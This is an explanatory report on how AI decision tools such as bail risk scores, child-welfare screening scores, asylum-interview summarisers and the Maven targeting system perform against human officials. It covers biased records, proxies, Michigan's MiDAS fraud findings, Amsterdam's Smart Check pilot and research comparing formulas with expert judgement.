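# AI Decision Tools and Human Experts in High-Stakes Government Decisions: Bias, Error, Context and Reliance Under Time Pressure

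## What AI decision tools do and how officials use them

An AI decision tool is software that gives an official a score, classification, summary or recommendation but leaves the decision to the official. Military writers call it a decision-support system. The official may be a judge setting bail, a child-protection caseworker, an intelligence analyst or a commander choosing what to strike. Governments are drawn to these tools because files and sensor feeds hold more than staff can review, and because decades of research suggest that statistical models predict many outcomes better than experts do. The type of tool makes a good deal of difference to whether it is more accurate than the officials it advises, and to how far they should rely on it when they have little time to check.

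### Four kinds of tool

The simplest tools are risk scores, which turn facts on file about a person into a number that represents the chance of some later event. Judges in New Mexico and several other US states see one called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. It uses nine facts, including age at arrest, pending charges, past convictions and past missed hearings. According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide for courts, four of the nine count toward a score for missing court, seven toward a score for a new arrest, and five toward a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. Each fact carries fixed points, and the totals for the two scores are converted to scales from 1 to 6. A locally written table then matches scores to release conditions. A clerk could calculate the scores by hand, and the judge may depart from the result.

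Image-recognition tools find and label objects in pictures. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, at a time when its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a satellite company's chief technology officer, who said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. Maven's models draw a yellow box around a possible target in live drone or satellite video, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label.

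The Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir builds, grew out of that project. It is a data-fusion system, meaning software that pulls many sources onto one screen and ranks options. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. An officer picks a target that a model has detected on a single map and gets a ranked list of the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, compared by time to strike, distance and fuel. The officer can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. The system can also list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). After a strike, it can turn damage reports into a new list within minutes.

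Most of the published evidence for Maven concerns speed. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a team of 20 in an army exercise did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 in 38 days. CSIS concludes that the system speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its figures measure pace and staffing, not how often the targets were the right ones.

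Language models summarise documents or answer questions. The British Home Office uses one to condense transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run past 50 pages. In the 2024 pilot, decision-makers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster than colleagues without it, and the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found no change in the quality of decisions. But specialists had first read every summary and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the finding covers only summaries that had passed this check. The tool went into regular service on 27 April 2026. Decision-makers must still read all the evidence, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Norris, *Asylum*, 2026). The Home Office has since checked 203 summaries, of which 45 (22 per cent) failed, according to *The Home Office Is Using AI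 to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), a blog post drawing on official documents. The pilot may have applied a different standard, so this rate may not be comparable with the earlier 9 per cent.

A single system can combine these kinds of tools. Maven uses image recognition, and in late 2024 it added a language model, Anthropic's Claude, which analysts could ask about the battlefield and possible courses of action. The Pentagon broke with Anthropic in 2026 over limits on Claude's use and turned to other suppliers.

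### One piece of advice, from data to decision

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a risk score on its child-protection hotline since August 2016. When a caller reports that a child may be neglected, a call screener must decide whether to send someone to investigate, often on vague information. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the first 17 months of the score's use.

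The software first collects the county's child-welfare, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health records on everyone connected with the report. Errors can enter at this stage, before any model runs, because the county has fewer records on families that have never used a public service.

Two models, built from reports made between 2010 and 2014, then estimate how likely it is that the county will remove each child from home and that someone will call about the child again. Both events are proxies, meaning that they are recorded and used to stand in for harm to the child. Allegheny County's page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm", but removals and repeat calls record what officials and callers did, which may or may not track harm.

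Next the software converts each probability into a number from 1 to 20, with each number covering a twentieth of cases, and displays the highest number across both models and all the children. A 20 therefore means that the case is among the riskiest twentieth, but the chance of removal could be large or fairly small. The displayed score is the highest of eight numbers for a family with four children, compared with two for a family with one child.

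The screener sees the score without an explanation. If any child's removal score reaches 18, a "mandatory screen-in" label also appears. Despite this label, a supervisor can approve a decision not to investigate. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) calls investigation the default in these cases and reports that staff followed the label in 61 per cent of them between late 2016 and late 2018.

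For part of this period, the score on the screen was sometimes wrong because database queries returned zeros for some inputs, which could leave a family's history out of the calculation. Most of the resulting errors were small, but some moved a family across the threshold for the mandatory label. The screeners still had the information from the phone call and could open the underlying records themselves. They caught some of the errors but not all, investigating 66 per cent of the reports that carried the label and 57 per cent of those that carried it only by mistake.

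### The vocabulary of error

*Bias* is error in the same direction across many cases, as when a score rates every defendant from one district too high. *Noise* is unwanted variation in judgements of similar cases, as when two judges set different terms for defendants with the same charge and record. A fixed formula such as the PSA always gives the same score for the same nine facts. This removes noise from the scoring, though judges may still differ in how they use the score. It also means that any bias in the formula recurs in every case.

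A *false positive* is a case wrongly flagged, such as a farm lorry labelled as a missile launcher. A *false negative* is a case wrongly missed, such as a launcher with no label. How often a flag is correct depends on the *base rate*, the share of all cases in which the thing looked for is present. In an invented example, a day's drone video shows 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. A detector flags 90 per cent of the launchers and 5 per cent of the other vehicles, producing 90 correct flags and 495 false ones. It has classified about 95 per cent of the vehicles correctly, but an analyst who accepts every flag will be right only about 15 per cent of the time.

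*Calibration* is the match between a tool's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a tool is well calibrated, about 70 in 100 of the predictions it makes with 70 per cent confidence should come true. A score on a scale of 1 to 6 can't be read as a probability until someone measures how often the predicted outcome occurred at each score. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, did this for the PSA with 10,872 felony cases from two New Mexico districts. Among released defendants, 90 per cent of those with the lowest risk score for missing court appeared, compared with 48.5 per cent of those with the highest. The score does separate lower-risk from higher-risk defendants, but a judge who read the top score as "will not appear" would have been wrong about nearly half of the released defendants who received it.

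The remaining two terms describe the official. *Automation bias* means following a tool's advice when it is wrong and the error could have been noticed. For example, a screener sends an investigator because of a high score, although easily available records contradict it. *Algorithm aversion* means rejecting correct advice because it comes from a machine, such as when a judge sees one low-risk defendant abscond and ignores low scores from then on. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly studied automation bias in diagnostic tasks, such as reading cockpit instruments, where the truth can be known at the time of the decision. Studies of algorithm aversion have mostly involved forecasts of what people will do. A judge cannot look up whether a defendant will return to court, whereas an analyst with enough time can look again at whether a vehicle is a launcher.

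### Context, and what the dispute is about

Context here means facts that bear on a case but are missing from the tool's inputs, or whose meaning has changed since the tool was trained. The PSA counts a missed hearing in the past two years but has no field for the reason, so a defendant who was in hospital that day scores the same as one who fled. In a military case, the missing fact might be that a building once part of a base is now a school. US intelligence maps did not show that change at Minab, in Iran, before the American strike of February 2026. It remains unclear what part, if any, AI played in that strike.

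Specialists disagree about how much this matters. Severson and colleagues hold that structured risk scores predict offences better than professional judgement does, citing a body of research, but they still want judges to weigh what the score leaves out. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ from their training data, and that no software can remove the uncertainty from questions such as what an enemy will do next. De-Arteaga and colleagues favour having a person work with the tool and be free to overrule its score, though they acknowledge research in which people with such tools often decided no better than people without them. Others put accountability ahead of accuracy. Open Rights Group, a British campaign group, objects in its October 2026 report *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that the Home Office does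 not tell claimants when AI has summarised their case, and that the department's experts checked just 0.3 per cent of the summaries produced between April and July. A lower error rate would not resolve these objections. Evidence can settle the disagreement over accuracy, though the answer may well differ between bail scores and target lists.

### How widely governments use these tools in 2026

The fullest official count is the US federal inventory for 2025, published in April 2026, which lists 3,611 uses of AI. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that about half, 1,818, were in operation or on trial. It puts the growth over 2024 at 105 per cent, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69 per cent, because the first counts 1,757 uses in 2024 and the second about 2,130. Some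 of the growth also comes from changes in what agencies list. NASA went from 18 entries to 425 mainly because it began to include research uses, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

Most of these entries have little to do with decisions about people. The nearest official category is "high-impact" use, with 445 entries, and it covers only AI that serves as the "principal basis" for a decision or action. This test suits decision tools poorly because an official always makes the final decision, so an agency can argue that the tool was never the principal basis and drop it from the category. Brookings found that 32 uses lost their high-risk label between 2024 and 2025, including nine in law enforcement at the Justice Department. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's stated reason was that the AI was not the principal basis. More than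 85 per cent of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about testing, monitoring or appeals.

The inventory leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, for which the only figures come from officials' statements. A senior official said Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Not all of these users choose targets, since Maven is now also used for logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). General-purpose language models have spread further. Some 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel have used its GenAI.mil platform, about 500,000 of them nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil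 attracts about half a million 'power users'*). The platform began as an aid for office work, but officials plan to put the same class of models on secret and top-secret networks. *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) points out that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons does not cover tools that only advise.

No comparable count exists for state and local tools, but a single tool can spread widely. By December 2025, 12 of New Mexico's 13 judicial districts had adopted the PSA. Open Rights Group says Britain's Home Office uses two tools in every asylum decision, its summarising tool and one that searches country policy. Illingworth found that neither is on the government's public register of algorithms.

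## Checking what the tool learned from

Tests that use the same data as a tool cannot detect some faults in that data, so a tool can pass them all and still give an official a wrong score with high confidence. Suppose two police districts, East and West, each have 10,000 residents, of whom 1,000 commit an offence in a given year, a true rate of 10 per cent. Police patrol East heavily and record half of its offenders, but only a quarter of West's. Their files therefore hold 500 offenders from East and 250 from West, or 5 per cent and 2.5 per cent of residents. A model that fits these files perfectly will rate a resident of East twice as risky as a resident of West, though both are equally likely to offend.

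Developers usually test a model by comparing its predictions with records they set aside before training, but this test does not catch the mistake. The set-aside records also contain offenders at rates of 5 and 2.5 per cent, so the predictions match and the model looks perfectly calibrated. Ten times as many records would only reduce the statistical uncertainty around the wrong figures.

The recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of offences that police record. This gives 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05 in East and 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025 in West. The files contain only the product, so East's figure would be the same if its true rate were 5 per cent and police recorded every offence. Separating the two factors requires evidence from outside the files, such as a survey that asks a random sample of residents what crimes they have suffered.

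If the police act on the model, the error can grow. Suppose they move patrols from West to East, and the share of offences they record rises to 60 per cent in East and falls to 15 per cent in West. The next year's files hold 600 offenders from East and 150 from West, and a model retrained on them rates East's residents four times as risky as West's. The new figures seem to confirm the original model, even though nobody has changed their behaviour. Allegheny County's hotline score carries a similar risk, because a high score prompts an investigation, and investigations create records that a later model may learn from.

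A tool's advice can also change the outcome it predicts. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which higher bail made defendants more likely to reoffend. A judge who sets high bail because of a high score may therefore help cause the reoffending that the score predicted. If a high score instead brings a family help that works, the next dataset will record a high-risk family in which the predicted harm didn't happen.

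### Proxies

The police in the example counted the right thing, but unevenly. A tool can also learn from a proxy, which is a count of something other than what officials want to know. COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use, predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years or miss court, and officials read the result as "pretrial risk". A missed hearing is close to what a judge wants to know, but an arrest is a less direct measure of crime because it also depends on where the police were.

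The clearest example in Wang and colleagues' paper is ImpactPro, a tool Optum sold to pick out patients for a programme of extra care. It predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for medical need. But people who struggle to get treatment cost less than equally sick people who get it easily, so the tool could predict costs well and still underrate the first group's need. Comparing the actual health of patients with the same score would reveal this problem, but checking the predictions against later bills would not.

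### Labels made for another purpose

A label is the answer attached to each training example, such as "launcher" or "fraud". Developers often reuse labels people made for another task, because new ones are expensive. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of using labels that describe facts to train a model that judges whether someone broke a rule.

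The researchers wrote four fictional rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a policy on dogs in apartment buildings and a code for comments in an online forum. Each rule banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each rule, they used 2,000 pictures or comments, and 20 online workers from each of two groups labeled every item. Workers in the factual group marked which features were present without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted any marked feature as a violation. Workers in the judging group read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then chose their reasons from the same list of features. Logically, the two methods should produce the same answers.

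The factual labels produced more violations under all four rules, by less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and by 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups differed significantly on 3.5 per cent of the individual comments, 37.8 per cent of the meals, and 63 per cent of the meals whose features the workers disputed. Telling the factual group about the setting, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school, did not close the gap.

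Models trained on the factual labels were also harsher. When the researchers tested them against the workers' direct judgements, they were less accurate than models trained on those judgements and wrongly reported more violations. Using the factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the labels or discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the data. For forum comments, switching to labels made for the purpose raised accuracy by 5.5 per cent, compared with 2.1 per cent from moving to a larger model.

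These were online workers applying made-up rules, so the gap may be a different size for judges or benefits officers. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake would harm someone, but they leave open whether this more lenient way of judging is correct. Still, if an agency wants a tool to apply a rule as its own officials would, those officials should label the examples with the rule in front of them. The same caution applies to imagery, where the label "armed vehicle" describes what is in the picture but does not establish whether anyone may lawfully strike it.

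### Missing and stale facts in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency provides the best-quantified example of the effects of missing and outdated facts. From October 2013 to August 2015, its computer system, MiDAS, searched claimants' records for discrepancies and issued findings of fraud, many without human involvement. Penalties could reach four times the overpayment.

The published error rates for MiDAS measure different things. The state Auditor General's audit of February 2016 looked at appeals and found that judges upheld only 8 per cent of the fraud findings that came before them, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so this figure could overstate the error rate among all findings. The much-quoted 93 per cent error rate, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported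 that December, came from a partial review. The fullest count is in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), which covers all 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that had gone on to an investigator.

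A reversal did not always mean that the claimant was owed the money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The system had no way to assess intent. A federal judge described its procedure in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. When MiDAS detected a discrepancy, it sent a questionnaire, and if no answer arrived within 10 days (14 for people who used paper mail), it recorded intentional misrepresentation. Some people had stopped claiming benefits months earlier and no longer read the agency's messages. One woman's questionnaire went to an address she had left.

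The wage data caused a further problem because employers reported earnings by quarter, while entitlement depended on weekly earnings. The agency therefore spread each quarter's pay evenly over its weeks. Suppose a worker earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the remaining nine. Averaging assigns $400 to each of the 13 weeks, so the worker appears to have hidden wages in all nine weeks of the claim. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72 per cent of the reversed fraud determinations to this averaging, in a partly finished review of cases that staff had handled. The agency reversed such cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so these reversals show that the evidence was inadequate, but some of the claimants may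 have worked during the weeks they claimed.

The agency had other facts that never reached the program. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation, describes records that went missing or became unusable when the agency moved from a 30-year-old mainframe, and faxed forms that staff scanned into a separate system that MiDAS could not read. One landscaping worker had correctly reported leaving a job, and the agency's representative conceded at the hearing that there had been no fraud. Judges were pointing to such faults by spring 2014, more than a year before the agency switched off the automatic findings.

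MiDAS ran on "logic trees", fixed rules that the agency had written, and did not learn from data. The court called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". So even a tool without machine learning can turn bad records into errors that look certain. The reversal rate was much lower where an investigator took part, but adding a person did not solve the problem. Staff who made fraud findings could apply the same logic trees, and they worked from many of the same files. An investigator can correct a missing or outdated fact only by finding it elsewhere, for example by phoning the claimant. Target files can also become outdated, as the map entry for the school at Minab did.

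### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes when it began designing Smart Check, a model for welfare applications, in 2019. That year, a scandal broke over a national algorithm that had helped to accuse tens of thousands of Dutch parents of childcare benefit fraud. At the time, Amsterdam's caseworkers read each welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements and visit homes. More than half of those investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and no bias against vulnerable groups.

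Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reconstructs the model from code and test results the city disclosed. The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which lets staff see how much each input adds to a score. It used 15 inputs, including past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

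Amsterdam's welfare tool was trained on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Caseworkers had chosen those cases because they looked suspicious, so the city had no comparable findings for people it had never investigated (the problem of selective labels). More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

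Before using the model in real cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with Western nationality, and men 14 per cent more often than women. The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers showed the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. One of the city's outside advisers had warned that a model trained on past investigations would learn the prejudices of the people who carried them out. That may have happened in part, but the model had clearly not just copied the caseworkers' overall pattern.

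Whether the model was biased also depended on the measure. In one set of results for the first version, it wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 per cent of all Dutch applicants, which suggests bias against foreigners. But among the people it flagged, 33 per cent of the non-Dutch and 40 per cent of the Dutch had given no cause for investigation, so a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. When the share of applicants who warrant investigation differs between groups, as it did here, narrowing the gap on one measure widens it on another. The city chose to equalise the first measure, the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it reflects how the burden of needless investigations is distributed.

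The city reweighted the training data to reduce the gap between nationalities. Among applicants who had warranted investigation, it gave more weight to those with Western nationality and less to those with non-Western nationality. It did the reverse among applicants who had not warranted investigation. This nearly removed the gap. The city did not try to correct for anything else, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. In internal tests, the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. *Researchworthiness*, the official public entry for Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register, still says that the tool can assess which applications to investigate "better than a staff member".

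The live pilot in 2023 did not confirm this. (The register dates it from April to July, Lighthouse Reports from June to August.) The model screened nearly 1,600 applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias also reversed, with the model wrongly flagging women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch applicants. The comparison with caseworkers is weaker than it sounds, because the Pulitzer Center's account says that a person screened the same applications by hand, while Lighthouse Reports says that the model had fully replaced the old screening.

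The model probably flagged too many applicants because half of the cases it was trained on were suspicious, a larger share than among ordinary applicants. A higher threshold would have reduced the false flags. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Lighthouse Reports gives no firm cause, and some of the swing may be chance because each group had so few applications. In November 2023 the city official responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. He later said that it would have been very hard to justify a pilot with such bias. Members of the team had wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. The city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on outside consultants. It went back to relying on its caseworkers, although it had measured their bias against women and Dutch nationals and had not corrected it.

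### The case against deciding people's cases by prediction

Wang, Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan expect failures like these. They criticise "predictive optimisation", the practice of using machine learning to predict an individual's future and then deciding that person's case based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 such systems and studied eight closely, including COMPAS and Allegheny County's hotline score. They set out seven objections and found full or partial evidence for each in all eight systems.

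Several of the objections concern data. The recorded target differs from the real goal, the training cases differ from the cases the tool will be used on (distribution shift), and accuracy differs between groups in ways that technical adjustment can't repair. Other objections would remain even with excellent records. Much of what happens in a person's life can't be predicted by any method. People change their behaviour to suit the score. Proper appeals take time and money, which reduces the savings that justified the tool. And an accurate prediction may not be enough to decide what to do. If a defendant is likely to miss court, a judge can't tell from the score whether jail, a reminder or a lift to the courthouse would help.

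That last objection answers a well-known defence of prediction by Kleinberg and colleagues, who argued that many policy problems resemble choosing whether to carry an umbrella. The choice has no effect on the rain, so a forecast is enough. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no such problem in their analysis, because the decision nearly always affects the outcome or several remedies compete. They conclude that these systems are illegitimate by default, and that the developer should have to justify each one before an agency uses it. At present, campaigners usually have to prove harm after a system is in use.

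Human decision-makers also draw on these flawed records. A judge reads the same arrest history as COMPAS does, and people add inconsistency. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked about the Amsterdam case why AI systems should meet a higher standard than human agents. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that dropping the model was a decision to return to a biased process. Wang and colleagues grant that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and biased, but note that a model trained on past human decisions would inherit all of these limits except the inconsistency.

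The reply answers anyone who treats the old process as a neutral default, but it does not show that a given tool is an improvement. In Amsterdam's live pilot, the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, just as the caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more accurate than theirs. A caseworker can also ask an applicant about something that looks odd, while a score is based only on the recorded fields. However, the city could measure the model's bias and adjust it within months, whereas it had not systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. An agency could also use a simple formula instead of the model or the caseworker's discretion. Wang and colleagues cite research in which formulas that a person can work out by hand were nearly as accurate as machine learning, and an agency can debate and publish such a formula in advance.

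Wang and colleagues' argument covers machine-learning predictions about what individuals will do, so it does not apply equally to all government tools. MiDAS falls outside it because it used no machine learning, and Smart Check fits loosely because it judged applications that people had already made. A model that labels vehicles in drone video is further still from the argument's scope, since whether a vehicle is a launcher does not depend on what the commander decides, much as rain does not depend on whether someone carries an umbrella. The data faults described above can affect all of these tools, but the presumption of illegitimacy needs a separate argument for tools outside that scope.

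### What better data can and cannot cure

More data of the same kind reduces only scatter. It helps when a tool has seen too few cases of some type, such as a rare vehicle or a small language group, but it does not help with the districts of East and West. An agency can do much more by improving the data. It can connect the missing files, confirm old entries, have officials relabel examples under the actual rule, and investigate a random sample of cases to learn what the records leave out. Random checks also help with feedback, because the tool's advice does not determine who is in the sample. However, some people will be investigated even though nothing in their file justifies it.

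Other faults remain even when the data are as good as possible. *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), an article on AI in war by Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, distinguishes prediction, which fills in missing information, from judgement, which settles which outcomes matter and how much. They argue that easier prediction makes good data and clear judgement more valuable, and that war often lacks both.

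In New Mexico, nearly half of the released defendants with the worst bail score for missing court appeared anyway. If that rate held for everyone with the score, a judge who detained them all would jail almost as many people who would have appeared as people who would not. A better model might improve that ratio, but deciding what ratio is acceptable is a value judgment that no dataset can settle. Amsterdam made the same kind of judgment when it chose a measure of fairness, and a commander makes one when deciding how much risk to civilians is acceptable in striking a missile launcher. A tool trained on past judgments of this kind reproduces the priorities of whoever made them, but its output looks like a finding of fact.

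### Questions to ask of a dataset

Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, recommend that agencies work through written questions about the task and the data when deciding whether to build a tool. The questions below follow the faults described here. An official can ask a supplier most of them without seeing any code. Several signs of these faults appear in records that developers seldom check, such as appeal decisions and returned mail.

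| Fault | Question | Sign that it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | What exact event does the tool predict, and how far is it from the outcome that matters? | Predictions match the records, but people with the same score differ on a direct measure of the outcome. |
| Uneven recording | Who looked for cases, where and how often? | Recorded rates follow patrols or inspections, and a random check finds different rates. |
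| Labels made for another purpose | Who labelled the examples, and did they have the actual rule in front of them? | Officials who apply the rule directly reject many of the tool's flags, most of all in close cases. |
| Missing facts | Which documents or systems can the tool not read? | People win appeals with papers that the agency already held. |
| Stale records | When did someone last confirm each entry? | Letters come back undelivered, and errors cluster in old or converted files. |
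| Feedback | Did earlier advice affect which cases entered the data, or how they ended? | Gaps between groups widen with each retraining while outside measures stay flat. |
| No agreed right answer | Would well-informed officials with the full file reach the same decision? | Each official gives the same answer when asked again, but the officials differ from one another. |

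## Comparing the tool with the experts it would advise

A tool trained on flawed records may still make fewer mistakes than the officials it would advise, since they often work from the same records. Psychologists have compared experts with formulas since the 1950s, and the formulas have usually done at least as well, though most were far simpler than today's AI. It is harder to tell how far that result applies to bail, child protection or military warning, because few of the studies tested real officials and many recorded outcomes for only some cases.

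### Why simple formulas do so well

The American psychologist Paul Meehl began this line of research with his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and statistical formulas had predicted the same outcomes, such as academic success, violence or a return to crime. The formulas used only some of the facts that the clinicians had, yet they were more accurate in almost every study.

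Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), pooled 136 comparisons and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than clinicians on average. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), report that formulas did better in 63 of the studies and clinicians in 8, while the other 65, nearly half, were ties. An agency might reasonably choose the formula in a tie because it is cheap and gives the same answer every time, but that is a weaker reason than greater accuracy. Most of the studies also came from psychology and medicine, so they are of little help in comparing formulas with experts at reading satellite images or judging another state's intentions.

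Even a simple formula can predict better than experts. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports how well an Oregon admissions committee predicted professors' later ratings of graduate students. The committee's judgements had a correlation of 0.19 with those ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A formula with statistically fitted weights for test scores, grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of 0.38. Putting the three measures on a common scale and adding them with equal weight gave 0.48. Dawes had comparable committee ratings for only 23 of the 111 students, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but equal weights beat the average human judge in all five datasets in the article.

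Equal weights work because the exact weights matter little once every factor has the correct sign. Suppose X and Y are uncorrelated measures, each with a variance of 1. One official ranks people by X + 2Y and another by 2X + Y. Each sum has a variance of 1² + 2² = 5, and their covariance is (1 × 2) + (2 × 1) = 4, so the two scores have a correlation of 4/5. The officials will put people in roughly the same order even though they disagree about which measure matters more.

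Experts are less accurate than such sums largely because they are inconsistent. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were neurotic or psychotic, then fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements. Each formula copied its clinician's beliefs, both sound and mistaken, and differed only in applying them the same way to every case. Of the 29 formulas, 26 were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

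Dawes still considers experts essential for choosing and recording the facts that go into the formula. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then fatal. The doctors' overall ratings of severity had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features the same doctors had noted did predict survival.

Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe research on 743 parole decisions in Pennsylvania from the late 1970s. The parole board followed its interviewer's recommendation in all but one. About a quarter of the parolees failed within a year, for instance by absconding or committing an offence. The interviewers had rated each prisoner's prospects and risk of future crime, but no rating had a correlation above 0.06 with any outcome. A formula using the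 type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules had a correlation of 0.22, which is better but accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in outcomes (0.22 squared).

### How much officials differ

American asylum decisions show how inconsistent officials can be. TRAC, a research organisation that analyses US government records, compares immigration judges within the same court, where the government says it assigns cases at random. TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) reports that one San Francisco judge denied 1.3 per cent of claims over six years and another denied 91.6 per cent. In TRAC's update to August 2025, judges' grant rates in the same court ranged from 4.8 to 97.1 per cent.

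If those first two judges heard similar cases, they would decide at least 90 of every 100 claims differently. Whatever the correct answers are, one of the judges must be wrong about each of those claims. Their error rates therefore add up to at least 90 percentage points, so at least one of them is wrong 45 per cent of the time or more.

But these are the extremes among 50 judges, and a typical pair would differ less. Some judges also handle specialised dockets. A six-year total can mix periods with very different policies, so judges who served at different times may look further apart than they are. The national denial rate rose from 50 per cent in June 2024 to 94 per cent in June 2026, according to *Asylum denial rates reach all-time high under Trump* (Washington Examiner, 2026). Still, *Refugee Roulette* (Schoenholtz, Ramji-Nogales and Schrag, 2007) found that an applicant's chances also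 varied with the judge's gender and earlier career, which have nothing to do with the merits of a claim.

A tool could make asylum decisions far more uniform, but uniform decisions are not necessarily accurate, since a tool that refused everyone would also be perfectly consistent. It is harder to establish whether a tool would make decisions more accurate, because no one records whether a refused applicant was in fact in danger.

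### The broken leg

Meehl also supplied the best-known objection to relying on formulas. Suppose a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but a friend knows that the professor has just broken a leg. The friend should ignore the formula, because it doesn't account for broken legs. The same may be true for a judge who learns that a defendant missed a hearing because of a hospital stay, or an analyst who knows that a building on the target list has become a school.

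The usual reply is that experts see broken legs too often. A real one is an established fact with an almost certain effect on the outcome, whereas most of officials' reasons for wanting to overrule a score are weaker, such as a defendant's manner in court. Weak reasons can quickly cancel out the gains from good ones. Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no predictions and is right 80 per cent of the time, and an official reverses it in 100 cases. In 30 of these, the official has found a real broken leg and corrects an error. In the other 70, the official has found nothing useful, so the formula was right in 56 and wrong in 14. In total, the official has corrected 44 errors and introduced 56. The official would break even only if about 38 of the 100 reversals were based on real broken legs.

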